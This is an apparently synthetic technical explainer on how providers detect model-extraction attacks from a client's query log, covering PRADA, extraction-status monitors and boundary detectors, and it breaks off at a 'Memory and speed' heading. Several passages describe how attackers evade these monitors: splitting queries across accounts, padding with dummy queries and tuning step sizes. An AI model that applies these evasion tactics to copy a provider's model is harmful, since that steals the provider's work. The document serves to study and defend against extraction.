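# Detecting model extraction from a client's query stream, and how attackers evade detection

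## Model extraction and what a query monitor sees

Model extraction is the copying of a machine-learning model by someone who can only send it inputs and read its outputs. Companies that sell the use of a model usually keep it on their own servers, where its parameters stay private. Customers query it through an application programming interface (API) and often pay by the query. Each answer reveals a little about how the model maps inputs to outputs, so a customer who collects enough answers can train a second model to give the same ones and no longer need the original. The original is called the target model, and the copy is called the substitute model.

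Attackers want the copy for one of two reasons, which *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) calls theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants the product without paying to gather data and train a model. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a private copy to practise on, for instance to search for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Adversarial examples found on the copy often fool the target model as well.

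Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, used model extraction to make what they judged a reasonable copy of a popular image-analysis service for as little as $30. Extraction from language models, usually called distillation, now happens at scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude language models between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, who used thousands of fraudulent accounts.

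The provider's one advantage is that it can log every query, because they all pass through its servers. A query monitor is software that sorts this log by client (an account whose queries the provider can group together) and raises an alarm when a client's queries look like an attempt to copy the model. Most published monitors date from 2017 to 2023, and their designers tested them on small image classifiers, so the basic examples use images.

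### The extraction loop

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes extraction as a general procedure. The attacker gathers some initial inputs, called seeds, sends them to the target model and stores each input with its answer. The attacker then picks a network design and training settings and trains a first substitute model on the stored pairs. In each round that follows, the attacker uses the current substitute to produce new inputs, sends some or all of them to the target model, adds the new pairs to the collection and trains the substitute again. The attacker stops when the query budget is used up.

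A long run of queries costs the attacker more money and is easier to notice. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers need fewer queries if they work in rounds, using earlier answers to guide later queries. Some attacks instead send one large batch and train the copy once.

Juuti and colleagues ran an older extraction attack against a model that read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images. They started with 100 real digits, ten of each kind. After those 100 queries, the substitute model's agreement with the target model on test images, averaged over the ten digits, was 40.0%. After 102,400 queries, it was 95.1%. A traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes was much harder to extract. With about 110,000 queries, the same attack reached 16.9% agreement, and the best of Juuti and colleagues'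 own variants reached 62.5%.

### A copy that is right and a copy that agrees

Agreement with the target model is only one way to score a copy. Jagielski and colleagues separate accuracy, the probability that the substitute model gives the correct label, from fidelity, the probability that it gives the same label as the target model, right or wrong. With T for the target model, S for the substitute model and y for the true label of an input x:

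accuracy = Pr[S(x) = y]

fidelity = Pr[S(x) = T(x)]

Accuracy and fidelity would be equal if the target model made no errors. Suppose the target is right on 95% of inputs. A perfectly accurate copy then has 95% fidelity, because it disagrees with the target on the 5% of inputs that the target gets wrong. If the copy instead has perfect fidelity, it repeats those errors and has 95% accuracy.

A thief mostly cares about accuracy and would be glad if the copy beat the original. Reconnaissance requires fidelity, because a weakness in the copy is useful only if the target model shares it. Fidelity is harder to achieve than accuracy. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the attacker had all of the target model's training data and its training settings, yet the best copy reached only 93.4% fidelity. Functional equivalence is stricter still, since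 it requires the same output on every possible input, and attackers who train a substitute model settle for less. Jagielski and colleagues proved that there are two-layer networks, 3k neurons wide, for which functional equivalence takes on the order of pᵏ queries, where p is the number of values an input feature can take. With 8-bit pixels, p is 256, so extracting a network only nine neurons wide can take about 17 million queries.

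The attacker's goal affects which queries appear in the log. An attacker who wants fidelity has reason to probe close to the decision boundary, where the target model switches from one label to another, while one who wants accuracy can do fairly well with ordinary images.

### Where the queries come from

The attacker seldom has the target model's training data, and has to find inputs elsewhere. There are three usual sources.

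With a handful of real examples, the attacker can multiply them. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced a method for this, Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives that gives the change in each of a model's outputs for a small change in each input feature. The attacker cannot compute it for the target model but can compute it for the substitute. From each image x already in the collection the attacker makes a new one,

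x′ = x + λ · sign(∇ₓL)

where L is the substitute model's error on x, measured against the label that the target model gave, and λ is a fixed step. Every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker, in whichever direction makes the substitute model less sure of that label. The new images creep towards the decision boundary, and the target model's answers show where it really lies. The original evaluation set λ at a tenth of the brightness range.

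Each round doubles the collection, so n seeds grow to n·2ʳ queries after r rounds. Ten rounds turned 100 digits into 102,400 queries, 99.9% of them synthetic (computed by the attacker). *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reduced the number by doubling the collection for only s rounds and then adding k randomly chosen new inputs in each remaining round, for a total of n·2ˢ + k(r − s). With 100 seeds, three doublings and then seven rounds of 400 new inputs, the total is 3,600.

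In such an attack, each synthetic image is a fixed step away from the image it was made from, so the distances between queries cluster around a few values. Benign traffic, which comes from clients who are not copying the model, does not normally show this pattern. The attacker would struggle without real seed images. When Juuti and colleagues ran an attack that started from random pixels, the copy agreed with the target model on 6.3% of the digits after 102,400 queries.

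Attacks that use surrogate data, meaning real inputs from some other source, leave a very different log. Knockoff Nets, an attack by Orekondy and colleagues, takes its queries from a large public collection such as the 1.2 million photographs of the ImageNet challenge. The attacker needs no examples from the target model's field and doesn't need to know what its classes mean. The simple version draws photographs at random, while the adaptive version uses a small learning algorithm to choose which category to draw from next. The algorithm favours categories on which the target model gives confident answers, those that bring in a variety of labels, and those that the substitute model still gets wrong. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses the adaptive version as one of its two test attacks.

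Here each query is a genuine photograph, and the queries don't form families. If anything gives the attacker away, it is the subject matter. Orekondy and colleagues measured what share of each target model's classes also occur among the ImageNet categories. The figure was 1% for a classifier of 200 bird species and zero for one that grades diabetic eye disease. A client who sends thousands of pictures of dogs and furniture to an eye-disease service is not seeking a diagnosis. Such queries are out-of-distribution, meaning that they are unlike the data on which the provider trained the model. The clue weakens as the target model becomes more general. For a classifier of 256 everyday kinds of object, the overlap was 42%, so many of the attacker's pictures would have been on topic.

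In data-free extraction, attackers use no real inputs and instead train a second network, a generator, to make the queries. *D-ADD* (2025) describes two goals for such a generator: inputs to which the target model responds with high confidence, or inputs on which the target and substitute models differ most. Neither goal requires the inputs to look like real pictures, so the queries need not resemble anything a customer would send. The clearest sign of these attacks is the number of queries. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that two well-known data-free attacks, MAZE and DFME, need millions of queries where Knockoff Nets needs thousands.

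Much of this also applies to language models, which attackers copy using prompts instead of images. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, built test campaigns from public collections of mathematics and programming prompts, which are surrogate text data.

### Why one query is not enough

A stateless detector examines each query by itself and keeps no record of it, so it misses most of the evidence of extraction. A digit image made with the Jacobian method looks like a poor scan. A picture of a dog is an odd query for a bird classifier, but customers do send odd pictures, by mistake or out of curiosity. A stateless check works best on generated inputs, since some of them may look unlike any real input.

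If a stateless check wrongly flags one benign query in a hundred, an honest client who sends 6,000 queries will collect about 60 flags. The provider can hardly act on a single flag without driving away its best customers. If it instead waits until a client has collected an unusual number of flags, it has to keep a record of each client's flags, and the check is no longer stateless.

A stateful monitor stores something about each client's past queries and judges the record as a whole. Juuti and colleagues argued for this approach because extraction spans many queries, and they proposed modeling how successive queries relate to one another. Some properties exist only across queries, such as the distances between them, the share that is off topic and how the mix changes over time. Weak signs also add up. If ordinary clients of the bird classifier send one off-topic picture in twenty, a client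 with 300 off-topic pictures out of 400 stands out, even though no single picture would justify an alarm.

Detection depends on the provider's ability to tell which queries belong together. An attacker who splits a campaign over many accounts leaves only a fragment of it in each account's record.

### The parts of a monitor

Stateful monitors have very similar layouts despite using very different mathematics, and the designer of each has to make the same five choices. The table shows these choices for a monitor that counts queries, which is about the crudest possible.

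| Part | What the provider has to settle | In a simple query counter |
|---|---|---|
| Record | What to store for each client | The number of queries sent today |
| Score | How to turn the record into a number | That same number |
| Reference | What to compare the score with | Daily totals of past benign clients |
| Alarm rule | How large a difference triggers the alarm, and when to check | A total above 99% of the past ones, checked at midnight |
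| Response | What happens to a flagged client | An employee reviews the account |

The counter would catch a data-free attack that sends its millions of queries from one account, but it would miss an attack of a few thousand queries at a service with busy customers. More elaborate monitors may record the inputs themselves, or an embedding of each, which is a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together. They may compare this record with the model's training data, past traffic, or a theoretical curve. PRADA uses a theoretical curve when it checks whether the distances between a client's queries follow a normal distribution. When Khilar's monitor raises an alarm, the provider gets a short list of accounts for a person to review, while Anthropic blocks requests and bans accounts once it is confident that they belong to an extraction campaign.

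Three numbers describe how well a detector works. The true positive rate is the share of extraction attempts, or of windows of traffic containing them, that trigger an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of benign clients, or of benign stretches of traffic, that trigger one. The detection delay is the number of queries a client makes before the alarm. A provider can nearly always improve the true positive rate and the delay by making the alarm more sensitive, but this also raises the false positive rate, so each number means little without the other two.

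Even the false positive rate is hard to compare between studies, because researchers count different things. Juuti and colleagues split each simulated honest client's 6,000 queries into 120 stretches of 50 and counted the stretches with an alarm. By this count, a client with one false alarm has a false positive rate below 1%, but if the provider suspends accounts at the first alarm, that client is a false positive. Khilar counts whole weeks of traffic from many accounts together.

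Detection delay also needs care, because the client keeps every answer received before the alarm. In the experiment on handwritten digits, the 100 seeds were real digits, so a monitor that checks for synthetic queries could not have detected them. Juuti and colleagues found that an attacker who tuned the training settings more carefully than in the older attack got 82.9% agreement from those 100 answers alone. Even an alarm at the first synthetic query would therefore have come after most of the copying.

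## Estimating how much a client has learned

The provider logs both queries and answers, so it can train a copy of the model on a client's log, as an attacker would, and measure how good the copy is. This approach covers everything the client sends, including the real digits that a check for synthetic queries would miss, and the provider doesn't have to guess what extraction queries look like. In *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017) proposed two monitors for machine learning as a service (MLaaS). Each monitor assigns every client an extraction status, a percentage that estimates how much of the model the client could rebuild, and warns the model's owner when the status passes a limit the owner has set.

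Both monitors protect decision trees, which classify an input through a series of tests on its features, such as whether an applicant's income is above $40,000. Every path through the tests ends in a leaf, which holds a label. Kesarwani and colleagues chose trees partly because there is little progress to track when an attacker extracts a simpler model. An attacker can solve for the parameters of a linear or logistic regression with about as many queries as the model has features. The number of queries needed to extract a tree depends on the tree and the attacker's method, so a running estimate is more useful.

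### Training a tree on the client's queries

The first monitor keeps all of a client's queries and answers and trains its own decision tree on them. It then measures how well this tree sorts a validation set, which is a collection of labelled examples from the owner. The measure uses entropy, a number that expresses how mixed the labels are. With pᵢ for the share of the validation set S that belongs to class i:

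H(S) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when all the examples have the same label, and 1 bit when two labels are equally common. A tree T divides S into groups, one group Sₗ for each leaf l. The tree's information gain is the amount by which this division lowers the average entropy:

IG(S, T) = H(S) − Σₗ (|Sₗ| / |S|) · H(Sₗ)

The extraction status compares the gain of the client's tree, T_client, with the gain of the owner's tree, T_owner:

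status = 100 × IG(S, T_client) / IG(S, T_owner)

Suppose the validation set has 100 loan applications, 50 approved and 50 refused, so its entropy is 1 bit. The client's tree has two leaves. One receives 45 approved and 15 refused applications, for an entropy of 0.81 bit. The other receives 5 approved and 35 refused, for an entropy of 0.54 bit. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.54, or about 0.70 bit, so the gain is about 0.30 bit. If the owner's tree has a gain of 0.90 bit, the client's status is about 33%.

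That percentage can make the client's tree seem less accurate than it is. If each leaf is labeled with its majority class, the tree already classifies 80 of the 100 applications correctly, compared with 50 for a coin toss. An owner who set the limit at 50%, thinking that half a model was too much to lose, would get no warning about this client.

The estimate also depends on the validation set. If most of its examples belong to one or two classes, it provides little information about the rest of the model. Kesarwani and colleagues therefore have the owner score the set beforehand by training a decision tree on it and calculating how much of the entropy of the full training data the tree removes.

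### Measuring how much of the input space a client has covered

Storing every query and retraining trees takes a lot of storage and computation when a service has many clients. The second monitor instead stores only the smallest and largest value the client has sent for each feature in each leaf of the owner's tree, which together define a box for each leaf.

The box is a reasonable estimate of what the client knows, because the inputs that reach a given leaf form a box. If two inputs reach the same leaf, so does every input in the box with those two at opposite corners. To infer this, the client has to know which leaf produced each answer. In 2017, most decision-tree services disclosed the leaf, including BigML, the commercial service on which Kesarwani and colleagues ran their tests.

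The volume of a client's box in one leaf is the product of its widths over all features j:

volume = Πⱼ (maxⱼ − minⱼ)

Suppose a leaf covers ages from 20 to 60 and incomes from zero to $100,000. If a client's queries in that leaf range from age 30 to 50 and from $20,000 to $80,000, the box around them spans half of the age range and 60% of the income range, or 30% of the leaf's volume. For each class, the monitor adds up the volumes of these boxes and divides by the total volume that the owner's tree assigns to that class. The status is the average of the results, weighted by how common each class is in the training data.

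Because the method multiplies the widths together, the figure falls quickly as features are added. A client who has explored 90% of the range of every feature has covered 81% of a leaf with two features, 28% with twelve and 2% with 37. A client who keeps one feature constant has covered none of the leaf, however much the other features vary. The method also cannot use categorical features, such as a person's occupation, because they have no range.

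### The tests on BigML

Kesarwani and colleagues tested the monitors on four decision trees, each built for a different dataset. One tree predicted a US state from tax records, using the largest dataset, which had 191,283 records with 37 features. Another predicted how people like their steak cooked, using the smallest, which had 412 survey responses. The other two predicted people's happiness and whether Gmail would mark an email as important.

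Some of the simulated attackers sent random inputs and trained a tree on the answers. Others used a path-finding attack from *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), which recovers the target tree leaf by leaf. It varies one feature at a time and uses binary search to find the value at which the answer starts coming from a different leaf.

Kesarwani and colleagues compared each client's status with the share of test examples on which the attacker's copy agreed with the target model. Early in the path-finding attack, the first monitor's estimate was too high because the monitor trained its tree on all the answers together, while the attacker used them only to work through the leaves in order. The estimate became more accurate as the attack went on. The early figure is still defensible, since a cleverer attacker could have trained the same tree. The second monitor's estimate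 matched the copy's agreement more closely under both attacks. The researchers describe both measures as providing approximate information.

### Searching for clients who know most together

An attacker with several accounts can keep each of them below the limit, so the monitors look for the group of k clients who would know the most if they pooled their answers. Checking every possible group is infeasible, because 1,000 clients form more than 8 trillion groups of five.

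Kesarwani and colleagues use a greedy search instead. The monitor starts with the client who has the highest information gain. It combines that client's queries with those of each other client, trains a tree on each combination and keeps the client who raises the gain most. It repeats this until the group has k clients. Finding five clients among 1,000 takes 4,990 trees. The version for the second monitor combines the clients' boxes and looks for the largest joint volume. Neither version is certain to find the best group, because two clients with complementary knowledge may each appear to have learned little on their own.

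In one test, the second monitor tracked ten clients running the path-finding attack at the same time. After 1,000 queries from each client, it reported a status of 28% for a single client, 51% for three colluding clients and 69% for five.

However, all ten clients were attackers, so the search was not tested on the much harder task of finding colluders among honest customers. Any five busy clients are likely to know more together than one of them does alone, and a high joint status shows only that they could build a copy if they shared their answers. The owner also has to choose k without knowing how many accounts an attacker has.

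### Counting queries near the boundaries

A provider can detect the path-finding attack without estimating how much a client has learned. The attack uses binary search to find boundaries, so many of its queries fall very close to one. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, based a detector on this pattern. They took the idea from digital watermarking (hiding ownership marks in images and other media), where attackers also search for a boundary.

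The detector places a margin along the inside of each leaf's borders. In each leaf and for each feature, the margin begins where training examples become rare, so it is narrow where many examples lie close to the border. For each leaf, the detector calculates the share of queries that fall in the margin, and it raises an alarm when the average over all leaves exceeds 0.3.

Quiring and colleagues split each of five small public datasets in half, trained trees on one half, and used the other as an honest client's queries. They then ran the path-finding attack with and without a detector that blocks the client once the alarm goes off.

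| Dataset | Queries to copy the whole tree, no detector | Queries with the detector blocking | Share of leaves copied with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 108 | 38 | 9% |
| Carseats | 871 | 148 | 20% |
| College | 2,216 | 244 | 10% |
| Orange Juice | 4,804 | 846 | 20% |
| Wine Quality | 9,615 | 978 | 11% |

The honest client's final ratio never exceeded 0.2, so these runs ended without a false alarm. But the runs were short, from 75 to about 800 queries, and the queries came from the same source as the training data. An honest client whose cases differ from the training data would send more queries into the sparse regions where the margins lie, and could look like an attacker.

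The detector also looks only for binary search, and an attacker who uses it can lower the ratio by adding harmless queries. An attacker who instead sends ordinary examples and trains a copy on the answers has the same low ratio as an honest client.

### Honest clients learn too

Kesarwani and colleagues tested no honest clients, so the false positive rate of their warnings is unknown. Juuti and colleagues suspected it might be high, because a legitimate client can have good reasons to explore large parts of the input space.

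In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) simulated a legitimate user who sent 10,000 ordinary images of handwritten digits to a neural network with 99.4% accuracy. A copy trained on the answers was 98.4% accurate. The simulated user was not trying to extract the model, but a perfect measure of learning would put that user close to 100%. Extraction status therefore indicates which clients could build a copy, but it is weak evidence that a client is building one. It is a sound basis for charging clients more or answering them more slowly as the figure rises.

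The warning can also come too late when the protected model is not a tree. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested it on a logistic regression spam filter. The attack repeats each query many times to average out any random noise the provider adds to the answers. After about 800 queries, the copy agreed with the filter on 70% of test emails, while the warning stood at 29%. The warning did not pass 60% until about 1,700 queries, when agreement had reached 90%.

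Yan and colleagues attribute the gap to the monitor's use of a decision tree to represent a different kind of model, which loses information. The scale itself may also account for part of the gap. In the loan example, the protected model was itself a decision tree, yet a status of 33% still corresponded to 80% correct labels.

### Neural networks

Neural networks have no equivalent of a decision tree's leaves and boxes. If two inputs fall in the same leaf of a tree, everything in the box between them has the same label. A neural network's class regions have irregular shapes, so two images classified as sevens don't determine the labels of the images between them. Volume isn't a useful measure either, because a small digit image has 784 pixels, and a client who explored 90% of the range of every pixel would have covered practically none of the space. Kesarwani and colleagues left neural networks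 to future work, and other researchers have since tried several alternatives.

Yan and colleagues compare each query and its answer with the owner's training data. Their monitor calculates how strongly the pair correlates with each training example, then adds the matching information to the client's total, excluding whatever the client's earlier queries already contained. The owner doesn't need a second model. On the spam filter, the monitor's estimate was 61% when the copy's agreement was 70%, and 82% when it was 90%, much closer than the tree-based warning. They also applied the monitor to neural networks, but all their datasets were tables with 5 to 112 features, which are much simpler than images. An honest client's inputs normally resemble the training data, so the estimate probably rises for honest clients too.

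Dziedzic and colleagues borrow their measure from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what answers reveal about the data behind them. The provider trains many separate models, called teachers, on parts of its training data. For each query, the teachers vote on the label, and the provider adds random noise to the vote counts. The privacy cost of the query depends on the chance that the noise changes the winner. With n₁ votes for the leading label, nᵢ for each other label i, and σ for the size of the noise, the formula for this chance is

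½ · Σᵢ erfc((n₁ − nᵢ) / 2σ)

where erfc is the complementary error function, which falls from 1 towards zero as the lead grows. For digits, Dziedzic and colleagues used 250 teachers and set σ to 10. If the teachers split 240 to 10, the chance is practically zero. If they split 130 to 120, it is about 24%. The monitor adds up the costs and has to store only one number per client.

| Client | Queries | Total privacy cost | Accuracy of the copy |
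|---|---|---|---|
| Honest client, ordinary digits | 10,000 | 2,576 | 98.4% |
| Knockoff Nets, random photographs | 10,000 | 5,301 | 98.7% |
| Jacobian method | 10,000 | 2,422 | 81.4% |
| MixMatch, ordinary digits | 8,000 | 2,047 | 99.5% |

Knockoff Nets queries scored twice as high on this measure as the honest client's, yet the two copies were about equally good. The measure seems to respond to how unfamiliar the queries are, which is a useful clue but not the same as how much the client has learned. The gap was much smaller for a classifier of everyday photographs (CIFAR-10), where 9,000 Knockoff Nets queries scored only 18% higher than the honest client's.

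How much a client can learn from a set of answers depends on what else the client has, which the provider can't see in the query log. The MixMatch attack, for example, trains the copy on the target model's answers together with an equal number of unlabelled images that the attacker never sends to the provider. On CIFAR-10, it produced a copy with 91.7% accuracy from 8,000 queries, while the honest client's 9,000 queries produced one with 65.7%. The estimated information leakage per query was almost the same for both.

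How much a client learns also depends on the form of the answers. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) points out that class probabilities carry more information per query than labels do. A monitor that estimates learning from labels alone will underestimate how much a client learns when the answers include probabilities.

Other researchers have kept the idea of coverage but measure it inside the network. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *QUEEN*, use a small extra network that turns the target model's internal features for each image into a point on a plane, where each class forms a cluster. Around the centre of each cluster, the provider draws a circle whose radius R is the average distance of the training examples from the centre. A query that lands in the circle claims a small disc of radius r, unless it lies within r of an earlier query. Each disc has a weight s, which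 falls from about 0.92 at the centre to 0.5 at the edge, because copies trained on central examples turned out better. The client's coverage of the class is then

coverage = (r² / R²) · Σ s²

In the main tests, the provider started returning misleading answers for a class once coverage passed 0.2. If r is 1% of R, a client needs more than 2,300 separate queries in one class to pass that threshold.

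Chen and colleagues do not report how many honest clients would cross the threshold, but their CIFAR-10 results suggest that ordinary test images were enough to cross it. The defence lowered the target model's accuracy from 92.7% to 90.0%, even though it is designed to change predicted labels only after a class has crossed the threshold.

Coverage works better for encoders, which return an embedding instead of a label. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) divides the embedding space into 4,096 buckets, so that similar embeddings tend to share a bucket, and counts how many buckets each client has filled. With too many buckets, the monitor merely counts queries, and with too few, even a client with a simple task fills most of them.

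Clients who sent images for one ordinary task, such as recognising house numbers or items of clothing, filled less than 30% of the buckets after 50,000 queries. A client who sent ImageNet photographs filled about 80% after 100,000 queries.

The breadth of a client's queries separates attackers from honest clients here because the encoder can do far more than any one of these honest clients needs. Breadth would not separate them for a digit classifier, since an honest client sends all ten digits and so covers the same range of inputs as an attacker. Even for an encoder, the result depends on honest clients having narrow tasks, as all those in the test did. A photo-search company that sends pictures of every subject could fill about as many buckets as an attacker.

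## Testing the distances between queries: PRADA

An honest client may learn as much about the target model as an attacker does, but seldom computes one query from another. Some attackers start with a few seed images and compute new ones from them, at fixed distances from the old ones. Juuti and colleagues designed PRADA to look for such distances. The name stands for "Protecting Against DNN Model Stealing Attacks", where DNN means deep neural network.

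PRADA needs only the client's queries, the labels that the target model gave them, and a way to measure the distance between two inputs. It doesn't use the model's training data or parameters. For images, PRADA uses Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. Other kinds of input need other measures, and researchers have since adapted PRADA to text.

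### Recording the distances

For each client, PRADA keeps one list of distances, D, and a collection of images for each class the target model has predicted. Juuti and colleagues call each collection a growing set.

Suppose a client sends an image x and the target model classifies it as a four. If the growing set for fours, G₄, is empty, PRADA stores x there and adds nothing to D. Otherwise it measures the distance from x to every stored four and adds the smallest one to D:

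d_min(x) = min ‖x − y‖, over all y in G₄

The class is whatever the target model predicted, right or wrong, so the procedure also works for a picture that shows no digit.

PRADA then stores x only if d_min(x) is greater than a storage threshold, T₄. This threshold is the mean minus the standard deviation of the d_min values that the stored images had when they were added. The first image's value is set to zero, and the threshold never falls. The rule saves memory by leaving out images that nearly duplicate a stored one.

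The threshold also prevents altered images from making later ones harder to detect. Suppose an attacker starts with ten real fours, whose pixels range in brightness from 0 to 1, and each four after the first lies 7 units from its nearest stored neighbour. The set's ten distances are one 0 and nine 7s, with a mean of 6.3 and a standard deviation of 2.1, so T₄ is 4.2. The attacker uses the Jacobian method to change each of a four's 784 pixels by 0.1, which puts the altered image 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 units from the original. If the target model still classifies it as a four, PRADA adds 2.8 to D but doesn't store the image, because 2.8 is below T₄. PRADA therefore compares the next altered four with the real ones too, and the same distance keeps appearing in D.

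### Comparing the distances with a bell curve

Once D holds more than 100 distances, PRADA tests the list after every new query. The first image in each class adds no distance, so a client who has sent all ten digits faces the first test at query 111.

PRADA begins by setting aside any distance more than three standard deviations from the mean. In a normal distribution, only 0.3% of values lie that far out, so this step stops a few odd images from setting off the alarm. PRADA then calculates the Shapiro-Wilk statistic for the n distances that remain:

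W = (Σᵢ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance and x̄ is the mean. The constants aᵢ are derived from the average positions of the sorted values in a sample of n values from a normal distribution. W is the squared correlation between these constants and the sorted distances. It is close to 1 when the distances form a bell curve and falls as they depart from that shape. PRADA raises an alarm when W is below a threshold δ that the provider sets.

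Ten distances are enough to show the effect:

| Client | Distances, sorted | W |
|---|---|---|
| Sends ordinary digits | 5.5, 6.0, 6.3, 6.6, 6.9, 7.1, 7.4, 7.7, 8.0, 8.5 | 0.99 |
| Sends four real digits and six altered ones | 2.8, 2.8, 2.8, 2.8, 2.8, 2.8, 6.1, 6.8, 7.4, 8.0 | 0.72 |

With δ at 0.95, only the second client triggers the alarm. Juuti and colleagues also tried the Anderson-Darling and K-squared normality tests, but chose Shapiro-Wilk because it separated benign queries from attacks most widely.

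D contains every distance recorded since the client's first query, and the alarm switches off if W rises back above δ. An attacker can therefore try to make the distances look normally distributed again by sending dummy queries.

### Whether honest distances are normal

The distance between two random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, has a nearly normal distribution (a bell curve). A model's inputs also lie in a bounded space, because each pixel has a lowest and a highest value. Juuti and colleagues therefore expected the distances between an honest client's queries to be close to normal too.

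The geometric claim is sound when the space has many dimensions. The squared distance between two digit images is a sum of 784 squared pixel differences, and the sum of many independent terms is approximately normal. If every pixel is a random number between 0 and 1, the distance between two images averages 11.4, with a standard deviation of only 0.24. The claim is much weaker in few dimensions. Philip's *Probability Distribution of the Distance Between Two Random Points in a Box*, one of the two works that Juuti and colleagues cite for the claim, derives the exact distribution for a three-dimensional box. The result has different formulas for different ranges of distance, and Philip doesn't suggest that it is normal. Real images fall between these cases because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so the terms in the sum aren't fully independent.

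However, PRADA doesn't record distances between random pairs. It records the distance to the nearest stored image, which is the smallest of many distances, and minimums follow a different law. Let F(u) be the probability that a random pair of points is closer together than u. For N stored points spread evenly through the space, the probability that the nearest one is closer than u is

1 − (1 − F(u))ᴺ

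If 1% of random pairs are closer than u, a new point has a 63% chance of lying that close to at least one of 100 stored points. As the number of stored points grows, the distribution of the smallest distance approaches one of a few standard shapes. *PRIVET* (Szatkownik, Decelle and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to find generated records that lie suspiciously close to a model's training data. It fits nearest-neighbour distances with a Weibull or a Gumbel curve, neither of which is normal. *Distance statistics in random media* (2015) derives a normal distribution for the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, but only when k is large, whereas PRADA uses the distance to the nearest neighbour (k = 1).

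Three other features of the method make the list less like a bell curve. The distances are not independent, because many queries share the same stored neighbours. The sets grow, so later queries tend to have closer neighbours than earlier ones. And D mixes all the classes, although some digits vary much more than others. Handwritten 1s are mostly a single stroke and lie close together, while 8s are more spread out.

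So an honest client's distances aren't necessarily normal. PRADA can still work because the provider sets δ from observed traffic, not from theory. Juuti and colleagues suggest running the monitor on benign traffic alone for a training period, then choosing the highest δ that gives no false alarm. A smooth, slightly skewed hump still has a high W. Weibull curves with a shape parameter around 3.6 are almost symmetrical and would pass for normal, while a tall spike at 2.8 would not.

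PRADA requires honest clients to have a higher W than attackers, but geometry doesn't guarantee this. Whether they do depends on the service, its customers and the attack. W can be low for an honest client whose images come in clumps and high for an attacker whose images aren't derived from one another, and tests have found both cases.

### The original tests

Juuti and colleagues protected two target classifiers, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for German road signs (GTSRB), and replayed the queries of four attacks one at a time.

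The Jacobian attack was the older one that alters a few real images. In a variant of their own, the researchers pushed each image towards a randomly chosen class in several small steps, changing each pixel by at most a quarter of the brightness range in total. Another variant, which they ran only on road signs, randomly shifts the colours of the whole image. The line-search attack uses no real images. It starts with 5,000 images of random pixels and searches the lines between them for the target model's decision boundary.

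For comparison, the PRADA paper simulated 30 benign clients, each sending 6,000 images. Each of six image sources supplied five clients. The digit model received MNIST digits, US Postal Service (USPS) digits and random pixels, while the road-sign model received German signs, Belgian signs and random pixels.

They also simulated a self-driving car, which photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. They used 207 sequences of 30 pictures each and ran the test five times, each time with the sequences in a different order.

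The table shows how many queries the attacker had sent when the alarm went off.

| Target model | δ | False positive rate | Jacobian attack | Random-class variant | Colour variant | Line search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.95 | 0.0% | 120 | 140 | not run | 5,560 |
| Digits | 0.96 | 0.0% | 120 | 130 | not run | 5,560 |
| Road signs | 0.87 | 0.0% | 430 | missed | 550 | 5,020 |
| Road signs | 0.90 | 0.6% | 430 | missed | 480 | 5,020 |
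| Road signs | 0.94 | 0.1%, leaving out the car sequences | 430 | 440 | 440 | 5,020 |

Most alarms came soon after the attacker switched from one kind of query to another. The image-altering attacks began with 100 real seed images for digits and 430 for road signs. At the higher thresholds, PRADA then detected them within 30 altered images on digits and within ten on road signs. The line-search attack went undetected for longer because its first 5,000 queries, all random pixels, looked benign. That delay did little harm because the attack copies these models very poorly. On road signs, it reached only 0.2% agreement after more than 100,000 queries.

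Against the better attacks, the value of an early alarm depends on how much of the model an attacker can copy from the seeds alone. The digit seeds were enough to copy most of the model. On road signs, a copy trained on the 430 seeds reached 32.0% agreement, while the random-class and colour variants eventually reached 47.6% and 62.5%, so an alarm at 440 queries would have denied the attacker a good part of the copy.

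The random-class variant escaped detection at the two lower road-sign thresholds because its large steps put the altered images about as far from their neighbours as real road signs are from theirs. An attacker who knows this can choose the step size with this in mind.

Raising δ to 0.94 let PRADA detect the attack but caused many false alarms for the simulated car. Pictures of one sign lie close together, and the first picture of the next sign lies far from all of them. The car's distances therefore form a cluster of small values and a few scattered large ones, much like an attacker's. Juuti and colleagues concluded that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting.

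PRADA claims in its introduction to detect all of the earlier attacks, the Jacobian and line-search attacks, with no false positives. The results support this for both models, with δ set to 0.87 for road signs. But none of the three road-sign thresholds caught all four attacks without also flagging the car, and a service that reads road signs would likely have cars among its customers.

The 30 benign clients were also an easy test. Their images came from only six sources, and a third of the clients sent random pixels, which no real customer would do. Juuti and colleagues included random pixels to show that PRADA doesn't depend on a particular kind of data, but the result also means that PRADA accepts noise as honest traffic. They picked the thresholds by looking at the false alarms of these same clients, so the zeros in the table show that a suitable threshold existed, but are weaker evidence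 of how it would perform on new customers.

### Memory and speed

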